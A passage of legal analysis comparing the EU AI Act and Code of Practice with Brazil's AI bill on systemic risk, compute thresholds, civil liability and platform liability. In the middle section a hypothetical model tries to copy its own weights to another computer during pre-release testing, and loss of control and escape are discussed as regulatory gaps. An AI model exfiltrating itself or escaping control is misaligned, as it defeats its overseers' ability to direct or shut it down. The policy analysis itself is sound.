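- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
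- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. It then tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. It explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

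The chapter also sets deadlines for a first report on an incident. A company has two days after learning of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or a serious breach of fundamental rights.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, was on the list.

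A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them. Signing makes compliance easier to prove and gives the AI Office something specific to check. The weakness is that each signatory still writes its own framework and sets its own acceptable level of risk, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

### Brazil's Articles 29 and 30

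Article 29 of Gomes's November draft requires the developer of any general-purpose or generative system to keep documentation on the system's development and make a preliminary assessment of its expected risk levels, including any systemic risk. This assessment is optional for other AI systems. In making it, the developer must consider the uses it can reasonably expect and the bill's criteria for high-risk systems.

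If the assessment finds systemic risk, the developer must meet the requirements of Article 30 before commercial release. It must describe the model, document the tests and analyses used to identify and manage foreseeable risks, and record the risks that it could not remove. It may train only on lawfully collected data, and it must publish a summary of that data. It must also write instructions that other companies in the chain can understand, and design the system to use less energy and other resources. European law requires providers to record a model's energy use, but not to reduce it.

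Several senators proposed amendments to limit the rules on general-purpose AI further, but the Senado Federal's minutes show that Gomes rejected them because the text already confined the rules to systems with systemic risk. Yet much of what Article 30 requires, such as documentation, instructions and a data summary, is what the AI Act requires of every general-purpose model. Article 30 includes little of the AI Act's heavier duties. A developer must document the tests it carried out "as appropriate and technically feasible", but the article sets no standard for those tests and does not mention adversarial testing or protecting the model's weights.

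The last draft before the committee's vote, published by Senado Federal, does not exempt open-source models from Article 30. But the article applies only to release "for commercial purposes". The bill elsewhere counts free distribution as placing a system on the market, so a company that gives its weights away to attract customers would probably be covered. A university that gives its weights away might not be.

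Article 32 of that draft covers models that outside developers use through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The company behind the model must cooperate with the businesses that build on it for as long as it provides and supports the service, so that they can reduce risks and respect people's rights. Gomes added the phrase "to the extent of its participation" to this duty. The phrase protects companies from answering for their customers' products, but they could also use it to argue for doing little.

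The ANPD and the other regulators could simplify or waive any of these duties according to the risk and the state of the technology. Developers could use codes of practice to show that they comply with Article 30. The ANPD would approve the codes for general-purpose AI, and it could approve one modelled on the European Code, which would supply much of the detail that the bill lacks.

### The article that the committee deleted

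Until 5 December 2024 the bill contained a broader duty. Article 31 required the developer of any generative system, before commercial release, to identify, analyse and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information, free expression and access to information. The developer also had to give regulators evidence of its measures if they requested it in formal proceedings.

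The committee deleted the whole article. According to Senado Federal's minutes, Gomes's reason was that the bill must never serve to restrict free expression. That reason supports removing the three items about information and expression, but it does not explain why the committee also removed the risks to other fundamental rights and to the environment, which it could have kept without an amendment.

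As a result, the bill's section on general-purpose AI no longer expressly requires developers to reduce a model's risks. Article 30 refers to "managing" risks only as a purpose of the tests that the developer documents. Regulators could restore part of this duty through Article 17, which requires all AI companies to guarantee the safety of their systems, but that article also depends on regulations.

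Senator Nelsinho Trad proposed an amendment with safety measures for chatbots. Gomes at first rejected it, saying that the subject deserved a wider debate and perhaps its own law. In December he accepted it in part, but only by adding a clause that requires regulators to periodically study whether the law needs updating.

| Subject | AI Act | AI bill, Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | Systemic risk: evaluation and adversarial testing | All general-purpose and generative systems: preliminary assessment. Systemic risk: documented tests |
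| Reducing risks | Systemic risk: express duty | No express duty in the section on these systems; general duty of safety |
| Information for companies that build on the model | All models, with an open-source exemption unless there is systemic risk | Systemic risk: documentation and instructions. API providers: cooperation |
| Summary of training data | All models | Systemic risk, besides any disclosure under the copyright chapter |
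| Energy | Recorded in the technical documentation | Systemic risk: design to reduce use |
| Serious incidents | Systemic risk: report without undue delay | All AI companies, once regulators set a deadline and criteria |
| Security of the model itself | Systemic risk: protection of model and infrastructure | No specific duty; other cybersecurity law applies |

### A model trained with 3×10^25 operations

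Suppose a company based outside the EU and Brazil starts a training run in January 2027. It expects the run to take 3×10^25 operations, three times the European threshold, and plans to sell API access to the model in both markets from June.

In the EU, the company's first duty comes months before it has a product. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, companies should estimate a model's total training compute before a large run starts, so the two-week period for notifying the Commission would begin around January. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, its safety framework is due within four weeks of the notice.

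Selling through an API counts as placing the model on the market, so all eight duties apply by June, though the company has no incidents to report yet. A company outside the EU must also have appointed a representative there. It needs a copyright policy even though the training took place outside the EU. A signatory sends the AI Office its report on the model at about the time of release, and the deadlines for incident reports apply from then on. Further training does not restart the process, because the Commission treats the phases of a model's development as a single model.

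Customers who adapt the model rarely take over these duties. Under the guidelines, a customer becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. In this example, a third is 10^25 operations, which very few customers could afford.

None of the duties in Brazil's bill would apply in June 2027 unless Congress had passed it and the relevant articles had taken effect. The consumer code and the data protection law could still apply, but neither requires a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

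If the Senate's text were in force, the company would have to assess the model before release, regardless of the amount of computing. If it found no systemic risk, it would have few duties beyond documentation and cooperation with its API customers. If it did find systemic risk, all of Article 30 would apply. Regulators could ask to see the assessment and might disagree with it, but the bill gives them no figure or test for showing that the company was wrong.

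The bill requires developers to use lawfully collected data but does not specify which country's law applies when a company collects data in one country and trains a model in another. On the similar question for copyright, the AI Act's preamble applies the EU's rule wherever the training took place.

The last draft before the committee's vote also leaves unclear who would receive an incident report. Companies would report serious incidents to their sector's regulator, but a general-purpose model does not belong to one sector. The ANPD, which covers areas without a regulator, would probably receive the reports. The duty would begin only after the regulator had set the deadline and defined how serious an incident must be.

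The bill also treats a customer as the developer if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. Gomes refused to remove the second condition, reasoning that a new purpose can change the risk by itself. That makes sense when a company turns a CV-screening program into a credit-scoring tool. But when a model has no fixed purpose, it is hard to say what counts as changing it, and someone could argue that a small business has become the developer by putting the model to an ordinary use.

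### Do fundamental rights cover cyberattacks and loss of control?

The harm from a cyberattack easily fits Brazil's definition. Brazil's constitution protects life, security and property as individual rights, and health and transport as social rights. An attack that shut down hospitals or a city's trains would have a significant impact on several of these rights, and so would a biological weapon. The word "potential" in the definition means that regulators do not have to wait for an attack before acting.

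The assessment is the difficult part because Article 29 directs the developer to the uses it can reasonably expect, and a company could argue that breaking into a hospital's network is not among the purposes of its model. Gomes's draft expressly covers "reasonably foreseeable" misuse in a provision on human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 29 has no such phrase, and a lawyer would argue that the drafters left misuse out on purpose.

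Another part of the draft supports the company's argument. The criteria for adding new high-risk uses include a high potential for systemic damage, with cybersecurity as an example. The draft therefore connects systemic harm with cybersecurity in its rules for uses, but not in the definition that applies to models. A regulator could reply that the same word should have a similar meaning throughout a law, and the text does not settle the matter.

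Loss of control fits Brazil's definition less well. Suppose that in a test before release, a model tries to copy its own weights to another computer, and the test environment stops it. Nobody is harmed, and it would be hard to name anyone whose rights were at stake. The Code treats this kind of behaviour as evidence of a systemic risk because it shows what the model might do with more opportunity. Under Brazil's definition, the company would have to reason from the behaviour to a possible accident, and from there to an effect on somebody's rights, before concluding that the model qualified.

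The bill also exempts research, testing and development before release, apart from tests in real conditions. Gomes explained that the bill mainly regulates the use of AI. A model could therefore escape from its developer's own computers before any of the duties applied. The EU shares part of this gap, since a company that never puts its model on the market may have no duties as a provider. But for models headed for the market, the European notice comes during training, and the Code requires security measures before release.

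Batista's proposal to add "adverse event" to the bill's definitions would help. The term would cover a failure or unexpected behaviour that reveals a risk, even if it causes no immediate damage or security incident, so it would include the attempt to copy the weights. He proposed it to give users clearer information rather than to address loss of control, and the bill would also need to attach a duty to the definition. Adding foreseeable misuse to Article 29 would close much of the other gap.

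A definition based on rights can cover harms that the Code's four compulsory risks leave out. Mulholland discusses a 2025 lawsuit by parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their teenage son's suicide. A companion chatbot could cause that kind of harm to many people even if its underlying model was trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. In Brazil, its developer might have to treat that harm as a systemic risk. In the EU, the model would be classed as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designated it, using criteria that centre on the most advanced models, although other rules could apply to the chatbot itself.

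### Should Brazil adopt a compute threshold?

Developers know roughly how much computing a training run will take because they have to pay for it, so a compute threshold is useful before anyone can test the model. Among models of the same generation and similar design, those trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. Universities and small firms can't afford very large runs, so the rules don't cover them. A regulator with few engineers can check a compute figure against a company's records much more easily than it can establish whether a model could help attack a power grid.

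Compute is only loosely related to capability, however, and the relationship changes. Better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model reason for longer when it answers, which improves results without adding to training compute. When EU legislators agreed on 10^25 operations in December 2023, only a handful of models exceeded that threshold. Within two years dozens did, and many of them were no longer among the most capable. A fixed threshold therefore covers old models that pose little new risk and can miss small models that do pose new risk. It also doesn't measure how many people use a model, which matters a great deal for the harms that Brazil's definition covers.

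Gomes cited criticism of the European approach as disproportionate and static. The compute threshold is only partly static, since the Commission can revise the figure and designate models below it. The presumption determines which companies must come forward first, and a company can contest it.

Brazil could use the figure in the same limited way. A developer whose model exceeded it would have to send the ANPD its assessment and explain any conclusion that there was no systemic risk. Models below the figure would still qualify if they seriously affected people's rights. The extra cost would be small for companies that already notify the Commission, and the ANPD would learn about a model before its release instead of after a complaint. The figure would need regular review. The bill's clause on periodic studies provides an occasion for that, but Congress would have to add a power for regulators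 to change the figure.

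## Who pays when an AI system causes harm?

Risk classes, tests and impact assessments are meant to prevent harm. When they fail, the injured person needs someone to sue, a legal ground and enough evidence to win. Neither Brazil nor the EU has a compensation law specific to AI, so victims in both rely on general rules about defective products, carelessness and dangerous activities. Brazil came closer to having one, since the jurists who drafted its AI bill tied liability to a system's risk class. The Senate replaced their chapter with references to existing codes.

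### The jurists' two tiers

The jurists' chapter had three articles, which Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023) reproduces as Pacheco introduced them. Article 27 required the provider or operator of an AI system (the "operator" is now called the deployer) to compensate in full for the damage it caused. The duty covered financial loss and moral damage, the Brazilian term for harm to interests such as dignity or reputation, whether suffered by individuals or groups. It applied regardless of how autonomously the system had acted.

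The victim's burden of proof would have depended on the system's risk class. For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, the provider and the operator would have been strictly liable, each in proportion to its part in the damage. For all other systems, the court would have presumed fault and reversed the burden of proof in the victim's favour. A lender whose program wrongly rejected a loan applicant would have been strictly liable, because credit scoring was on the 2023 high-risk list. A company that used a low-risk scheduling program could have avoided liability by proving it had taken care.

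Article 28 allowed few other defences. The company could avoid liability by proving that it had not put the system into circulation, used it or profited from it, or that the damage came solely from the victim, a third party or an outside event unconnected with its business. For high-risk systems, following every rule was not a defence.

Article 29 kept consumer cases under the Consumer Code, which already imposed strict liability. The two tiers therefore mattered most to businesses and to people harmed outside a consumer relationship, such as job applicants.

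The European Parliament had proposed something similar in October 2020. Its plan would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable up to fixed caps and presumed fault for operators of other AI systems. The European Commission did not take it up.

The jurists' draft had two weaknesses for victims. First, even under strict liability, victims would have had to prove that the system caused the damage, and the draft's only mention of reversing the burden of proof was for systems outside the high-risk class. Read literally, it gave someone injured by a high-risk diagnostic program less help with proving causation than someone harmed by a music app. Second, each company would have been liable only for its own part in the damage, so a victim might have had to sue several companies and would have borne the share of any that was insolvent.

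### What the Senate put in its place

The Senate's chapter covers Articles 35 to 39. Articles 35 to 37 of Gomes's draft of 28 November 2024 match the version that Mulholland quotes from Congress in 2026, apart from small grammatical corrections.

Under Article 35 of the bill, the Consumer Code continues to govern harm in consumer relationships. Under Article 36, the Civil Code and special laws continue to govern other harm from AI that companies develop, distribute or use. To decide which kind of liability applies in an Article 36 case, a judge must consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk, and whether the parties already have their own liability regime. Both articles apply "without prejudice" to the rest of the bill, so a court could treat a breach of the bill's duties, such as a missing impact assessment, as evidence of carelessness.

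Article 37 requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof when the victim is at a disadvantage in the case, for instance through lack of money or technical knowledge, or when the way the AI works makes proof excessively burdensome. The reversal applies to every risk class and covers "the requirements of civil liability", which include causation as well as fault. The Senate's rules on proof are therefore in one respect better for victims than those in the jurists' draft.

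Under Article 38, companies that test AI in a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial with relaxed rules) are still liable for harm to third parties. Article 39 keeps liability rules in other laws in force.

The text thus keeps degree of risk, but as one factor for a judge to weigh. FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a guide for companies, describes high-risk systems as carrying a heavier burden of civil liability. Many judges would probably apply Article 36 that way, but it does not oblige them to hold a high-risk deployer strictly liable. In April 2024 Pro-Música Brasil (2024), the record companies' association, published a letter asking senators to go much further and make AI developers strictly liable, with the burden of proof always on them.

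### What Brazilian law already gives a victim

Brazil's Consumer Code of 1990 makes suppliers strictly liable for defects in products (Article 12) and services (Article 14). A service is defective if it lacks the safety a consumer can reasonably expect, and inadequate information about its risks also creates liability. The supplier avoids liability only by proving that the defect does not exist, that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame, or, for products, that it did not put the item on the market.

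Under Article 17 of Brazil's Consumer Defense Code, anyone injured by a defective product or service counts as a consumer, even if they never bought it. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for ordinary federal law, has applied the code to free internet services because the companies earn money from them indirectly. The code also protects some small businesses that are vulnerable in relation to their supplier. During the AI bill's first year in the Senate, *Artificial intelligence (AI) and consumer's damage* (Bessa and Nunes, 2023) examined liability to consumers for products and services that use AI.

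The Civil Code of 2002 applies to everyone else. It ordinarily requires fault, but the sole paragraph of Article 927 imposes strict liability when the defendant's usual activity, by its nature, creates a risk to the rights of others. The Supreme Court relied on this clause in 2020 when it accepted that employers can be strictly liable for accidents in specially dangerous work. Whether running an AI system counts as a risky activity remains unsettled. Operating a driverless truck seems to qualify easily. A CV-screening program poses no physical danger, but the clause refers to the rights of others, so a lawyer could argue that it covers discrimination. Article 931 also makes businesses liable without fault for damage caused by products they put into circulation, though courts have not settled whether an online AI service is a product.

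Judges can already shift the burden of proof in both kinds of case. The Consumer Code allows it when the claim is plausible or the consumer is at a disadvantage, and the Code of Civil Procedure allows it when proof would be impossible or excessively difficult. If a party refuses without good reason to produce a document, the judge can accept as true what the other side wanted to prove with it. The main change in Article 37 is to make shifting the burden of proof mandatory rather than discretionary.

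That duty may conflict with the Code of Civil Procedure, which forbids reversing the burden of proof if the other side would then have a burden it could not meet. A developer could argue that nobody, itself included, can explain why a large model gave a particular answer. Article 37 has no such exception, so if the bill became law, the courts would have to decide whether the Code's older limit still applied.

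### Why the EU dropped its AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives. One became the Product Liability Directive. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people and businesses bring fault-based claims under national law for harm caused by AI.

It would have made claims easier to prove in two ways, without creating a new ground for suing. First, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system if the claim was plausible, and could have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care if it refused. Second, if the claimant established a breach of a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, and the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused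 the damage. For example, if a company had skipped a required test of its chatbot, the claimant would have had to show that the chatbot's wrong answer caused the injury, but not exactly how the missing test led to that answer.

The proposal stalled. Several governments doubted that it was needed beside the AI Act and the new product rules, and technology companies opposed it. Consumer groups thought it too weak because victims would still have had to prove fault. On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme because it foresaw no agreement, and it withdrew the proposal that October. Axel Voss, the member steering the text through the European Parliament, blamed industry lobbying. The Commission was also cutting back digital regulation by then, so deadlock may not have been the only reason.

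The EU has no common rule for AI harm that falls outside product liability. A victim of discrimination by an AI system, for example, must rely on national law and whatever help the EU's equality directives give.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The directive replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. Software now counts as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the preamble expressly includes AI systems. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in it.

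The directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, but AI services change constantly, which complicates this cut-off. According to the preamble, a product counts as newly marketed when a software update or its own continued learning substantially modifies it. A chatbot first released in 2025 could therefore come under the directive after a major update in 2027.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

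The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but several rules make this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the defendant does not comply, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the victim has proved the defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

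Brazil's Article 37 requires less of the victim at that last stage, because the victim only has to show difficulty, not that the claim is probably right. The directive's rules for judges are more detailed, and companies can better predict what they will have to disclose.

The directive excludes more losses than Brazilian law does. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Financial loss counts only if it follows from one of these. The directive does not cover discrimination or breaches of privacy.

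| Point | Consumer Code (Brazil) | Civil Code (Brazil) | Product Liability Directive (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Final users, some small businesses, and anyone the defect injures | Anyone | Individuals, including people who did not buy the product |
| Ground | Defect, without fault | Fault, or strict liability for risky activities and products | Defect, without fault |
| Losses | Financial loss and moral damage | Financial loss and moral damage | Injury, private property and private data, with the losses that follow; moral damage if national law allows |
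| Several companies responsible | Victim can claim the whole sum from any of them | Victim can claim the whole sum from any of them | Victim can claim the whole sum from any of them |
| Time to sue | Five years from learning of the damage and who caused it | Usually three years; longer for breach of contract | Three years from learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable; normally no later than ten years after marketing |

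Manufacturers keep an important defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared after release if the cause was an update within its control, or the lack of an update needed for safety.

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has taken the opposite position on undiscoverable defects. In 2020 it held a drug company liable to a patient whose Parkinson's medicine had caused compulsive gambling, a side effect the leaflet did not list. The court treated a risk that nobody could have known about as a defect present in the product from the start. An AI developer whose model behaved in a way no test had revealed would face that precedent in a consumer case.

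### A chatbot gives dangerous advice

Suppose a São Paulo company sells a medical advice app that uses a foreign developer's general-purpose model through an API. A user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether an ordinary anti-inflammatory is safe for back pain. The chatbot replies that it is, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The user bleeds internally, pays R$35,000 in hospital bills and loses R$65,000 in earnings, for a total loss of R$100,000.

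In Brazil the user would sue the app company for a defective service, and probably the model's developer as well, since the code lets consumers claim against every supplier that contributed to the harm. The developer would have a weak defense if it replied that its only customer was the app company, because the code protects accident victims whether or not they have a contract. A better argument is that the model was sound and the app company had configured it badly or ignored the developer's instructions. If a doctor had relied on the chatbot, the doctor's liability would depend on fault under a special rule for independent professionals.

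The user would have to prove the injury, the losses and the causal link. The chat log records the answer, and prescriptions show the warfarin. Causation is harder to prove because the user might have had an ulcer that would have bled anyway. If the judge reversed the burden of proof, the companies would have to show that the bleeding had another cause. Today the judge can choose whether to do so, but Article 37 would require it if the user was at a disadvantage, as most patients suing a technology company would be.

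The companies could argue that the service was not defective because the app warned users to consult a doctor. That argument would carry some weight for a general assistant but little for an app that sells medical advice. A clause excluding liability would be void. If the user had concealed taking warfarin, the companies could argue that the user alone was at fault. A smaller mistake by the user might reduce the compensation. The user could claim moral damages on top of the R$100,000. These claims and defences do not depend on the AI bill.

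The bill's risk classes would change little for this claimant. The 2023 list, in AGORA's English copy, made all health applications high-risk, and this app would clearly meet the Senate's narrower test of relevant risk too. Strict liability would not depend on high-risk status, but the documentation that comes with that status could be the claimant's best evidence.

Now suppose the user lives in Portugal and the app went on sale there in 2027. Under Portugal's version of the Product Liability Directive, the user could sue the app's manufacturer and, if the model was defective, the model's developer as a component manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the user could also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The user could recover the hospital bills and lost earnings because they result from a physical injury.

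The user would ask the court to order disclosure of test results and safety reports. An app that advises individual patients on medicines would probably be a medical device under EU law, so the court could presume a defect because the app lacked the required checks. Bleeding is a typical result of bad advice about warfarin, so once the user had established the defect, the court would probably accept that it caused the bleeding.

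The companies have a defence in Europe that would hardly help them in Brazil. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The app company would argue that its chatbot, too, only supplied bad information. The user would answer that the newspaper only printed a columnist's words, while the app generated the advice, which is what the customer paid for. The user has the better argument because the directive expressly covers AI software, but the Court has not decided the point.

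The companies could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. That defence would fail in the warfarin case, because the drug's leaflet lists the interaction and any competent tester would have tried it. It might succeed if the failure appeared only after a very long conversation.

If the bad advice had led the user to spend R$100,000 on unnecessary treatment but had not injured them, the Brazilian consumer could still claim under the Consumer Code. The Portuguese user could not claim under the directive, because they would have suffered no injury or property damage. Their claim would depend on contract law or national rules on fault.

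### When the claimant is not a consumer

Suppose instead that a large hospital group licenses the chatbot for its staff. The chatbot recommends wrong doses for several patients. Nurses notice before anyone takes them, but the group spends R$100,000 on repeated tests and cancelled appointments.

The group uses the chatbot in its business and has its own lawyers, so a Brazilian court would probably apply the Civil Code. Under Article 36, the judge would weigh the system's health advice, which suggests high risk, against the nurses' checks on its recommendations, which suggest low autonomy. Both parties are companies, and their contract may cap what the vendor owes. One judge could call medical AI a risky activity and impose strict liability, while another could require the group to prove that the vendor was careless.

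Article 37 might still help the group if the system was too opaque to examine, because that part of the article does not require the claimant to be weak. If the burden of proof were reversed, the vendor would have to show that it had tested the chatbot for dosing errors. The group would have had a simpler case under the jurists' draft, which would have made the vendor strictly liable for its part in the damage.

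The hospital group cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, because only individuals can. It would rely on its contract or on national fault rules. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have covered businesses, but would have helped them only with proving fault.

People who are not buying anything can find it harder than companies to get compensation. An applicant rejected by a retailer's CV-screening program has no contract with the program's vendor and is not usually a consumer of the retailer. In Brazil, the applicant would rely on the Civil Code and would need a judge to find that the screening was a risky activity or to reverse the burden of proof. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive does not cover the applicant's lost wages or discrimination. Under the equality directives, an applicant who presents facts that suggest discrimination by race, sex or another protected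 trait can make the employer prove that it did not discriminate. Bias against applicants from poor neighbourhoods would count only if neighbourhood acted as a proxy for one of those traits.

### Is the general law enough?

Mulholland argues that the Senate restated obvious rules and left AI's real difficulties to judges. She discusses causation in the most depth. Generative models choose their output by probability, so a victim often cannot reconstruct how a system produced a harmful answer. In the lawsuit over the teenager's suicide, a court must also decide whether months of conversation with a chatbot can be the legal cause of a person's own act. Mulholland suggests presuming causation based on risk. The victim would prove the damage and show that the defendant had created a risk of that kind of harm. The court would consider how likely the system was to cause such harm and how foreseeable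 the harm was.

Randomness alone is a weak reason for a new theory. Medicines also harm only some of the people who take them, and the Superior Court of Justice decided the gambling case under the ordinary code. In the warfarin example, the log shows what the chatbot answered, and the uncertainty is about what happened in the user's body. Mulholland's argument is stronger for harm that accumulates, such as when a credit system slightly disadvantages thousands of people from one ethnic group. Few of them would know, and fewer would sue. Brazilian associations and prosecutors can already bring collective actions, but someone has to detect the pattern first.

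EU law presumes that a defect caused the damage when the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. This is close to what Mulholland proposes, and Congress could copy it without adopting a new theory of causation. Article 37 of the bill achieves part of the same result by reversing the burden of proof. Mulholland welcomes it, but objects that it has no criteria for how much technical difficulty justifies the reversal, so a victim who can afford experts may obtain it more easily than one who cannot.

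The second complaint concerns harm to which several companies contribute. Mulholland prefers the jurists' rule that each company pays in proportion to its part in the damage, because it recognised that developers, deployers and others contribute together. That rule may be fairer between companies, but it is worse for the injured person than joint liability. Under joint liability, the victim can claim the full amount from any one company, which can then recover shares from the others. Congress could use joint liability towards the victim and proportional shares between the companies, as the Consumer Code does.

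Mulholland argues that the jurists' tiers pushed companies to assess and document risks in advance, and that the Senate reduced liability to paying for harm already done. This pressure is clearest in the lower tier, where a company could use records of careful work to rebut the presumption of fault. In the strict tier, good records would not have excused a company, but the prospect of paying for every injury would still have given it a reason to prevent them. The Senate's version weakens that incentive for companies that harm non-consumers, because a judge might require proof of fault. Mulholland infers from this that the change serves industry. The change does favour industry, but that does not show why senators voted for it.

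Mulholland also contrasts Brazil with the EU, whose AI Act kept the risk-based approach. The contrast holds for the duties companies owe regulators, but the AI Act has no chapter on compensation. On liability, Brazil and the EU have moved in the same direction, because neither now makes strict liability depend on a system's risk class.

Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, whose 2019 article Mulholland quotes, are more confident in the existing law. They argue that a judge who faces a new AI problem can usually find the answer by reading general rules in the light of the legal system's values, though they accept that some questions will need legislation. Brazil's general clauses support their view. Article 927 has no list of risky activities, so a court can apply it to a technology that did not exist in 2002, while a list in a statute goes out of date when someone invents a new use.

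Mulholland describes a São Paulo case in which a professional announcer alleged that a shopping centre's traders' association had used a copy of his voice in an advertisement made with a Microsoft tool. The trial judge dismissed the claim, reasoning that proof the voice was AI-generated was enough to clear the association. In October 2024 the state appeal court annulled that decision and ordered experts to compare the voices, holding that using a commercial AI tool did not remove the user's duty of care. Mulholland argues that the case confirms that judges have to invent standards the legislature should have written. Yet the appeal court reached a sensible rule using existing general law, although a clear statute might have avoided the wrong first judgment and the appeal.

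For consumers, Tepedino and Silva have the stronger case. Strict liability, joint claims and the power to reverse the burden of proof already exist, and the AI bill would add only a firmer rule on proof. For the job applicant and the hospital group, Mulholland's criticism is harder to answer, since Article 36 lists factors for a judge to consider but doesn't specify their legal consequences. Congress could fix that by adding a sentence that, in non-consumer cases, imposes strict liability for high-risk systems and presumes fault for other systems.

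Reviving the tiers would make the high-risk list more important, though, because later disputes over what belongs on it would also affect who pays for harm. Credit scoring is no longer on the list, so a rejected borrower who is not protected as a consumer might not benefit from strict liability.

The Civil Code may change in the meantime. A Senate committee under Pacheco is examining Bill 4/2025, a wide revision of the code. It held a hearing on the bill's liability rules on 11 December 2025, according to the Senate's minutes. If both bills pass, Article 36 will refer judges to liability rules that were not law when the Senate approved the AI bill.

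## What did Brazil's Supreme Court decide about platforms?

The compensation rules described so far cover harm from a company's own products and services. Since 2014, the Marco Civil has had a separate rule on when a company must pay for harm caused by content its users post, such as a defamatory video on a social network. The Supreme Court replaced most of that rule in 2025 and 2026.

### The rule Congress wrote in 2014

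Under Article 19 of the Marco Civil, the court order had to identify the content, and the judge set a deadline for removing it. A provider that ignored complaints but obeyed the order in time owed no damages. It could also delete posts on its own initiative, because the article only limited its liability for leaving them up. The rule did not cover copyright, according to *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in WILMap, Stanford University's database of intermediary liability law.

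The article stated its purpose, which Agência Brasil (2025), the state news agency, translates as "to ensure freedom of expression and prevent censorship". Its drafters reasoned that a company facing damages for every complaint it rejected would delete lawful posts to be safe. They also had the recent example of a clumsy court order that blocked YouTube across Brazil in 2007 because it was difficult to get one intimate video taken down, according to ARTIGO 19. That free-speech organisation takes its name from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, not the Marco Civil.

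Article 21 covered that kind of video and required only a notice from the victim. The notice was void unless it identified the material and showed that the sender was entitled to complain. The provider's liability was subsidiary, so the victim could seek payment from the provider only if the person who posted the images did not pay.

### Two complaints that reached the Court

In 2009 users of Orkut, Google's social network, created a community to mock a schoolteacher, calling her "ugly" and "unbearable". Orkut reviewed her complaint but refused to delete the community because it found no breach of the law or of its own policies. She sued in 2010 and won an order for removal and R$10,000 in moral damages. Google appealed, and the case became Theme 533 on the Supreme Court's list of general repercussion questions, with Justice Luiz Fux as rapporteur.

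Theme 987, whose rapporteur was Justice Dias Toffoli, began with a fake Facebook profile. Someone created it in the name of a person who had no account and used it to insult others. The impersonated person reported the profile through Facebook's tool, got no result and went to a small claims court. The judge refused compensation but ordered Facebook to delete the profile, which it did. The person won damages on appeal because the appeal judges thought Facebook should have acted on the complaint. Facebook told the Supreme Court that it had done what Article 19 required.

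Google won the Orkut case and Facebook lost the fake-account case. *O entendimento do STF sobre os Temas 533 e 987* (Cortez and Pilati, 2026) explains the difference by date, since the Orkut events came before the Marco Civil and the Facebook events after it. This explanation is incomplete, because the Facebook events also came long before the Court's ruling, and Facebook had complied with the article then in force. The type of content probably matters more for future cases. The insults to the teacher on Orkut were offences against honour, for which the Court kept the court-order rule, so Google would have a good defence under the new rules too. For fake accounts, a platform can now be liable if it fails to act after a notice, without a court order.

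The justices split differently on the outcomes of the two cases than on the constitutional question. Fux, who helped shape the new rules, was in the minority on the outcome of the case for which he was rapporteur. Justice André Mendonça, who had voted to keep Article 19 intact, wrote the prevailing opinion in that case, according to the case summary *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*.

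### Eight votes to three

The Court considered the appeals together between November 2024 and June 2025. By 12 June, seven justices had voted against Article 19 and one for it, according to the law firm Machado Meyer in *Brazilian Supreme Court changes platform liability regime*. Justice Cármen Lúcia joined the majority on 25 June. Justices Edson Fachin and Nunes Marques then voted for Article 19, making the final vote eight to three against it on 26 June.

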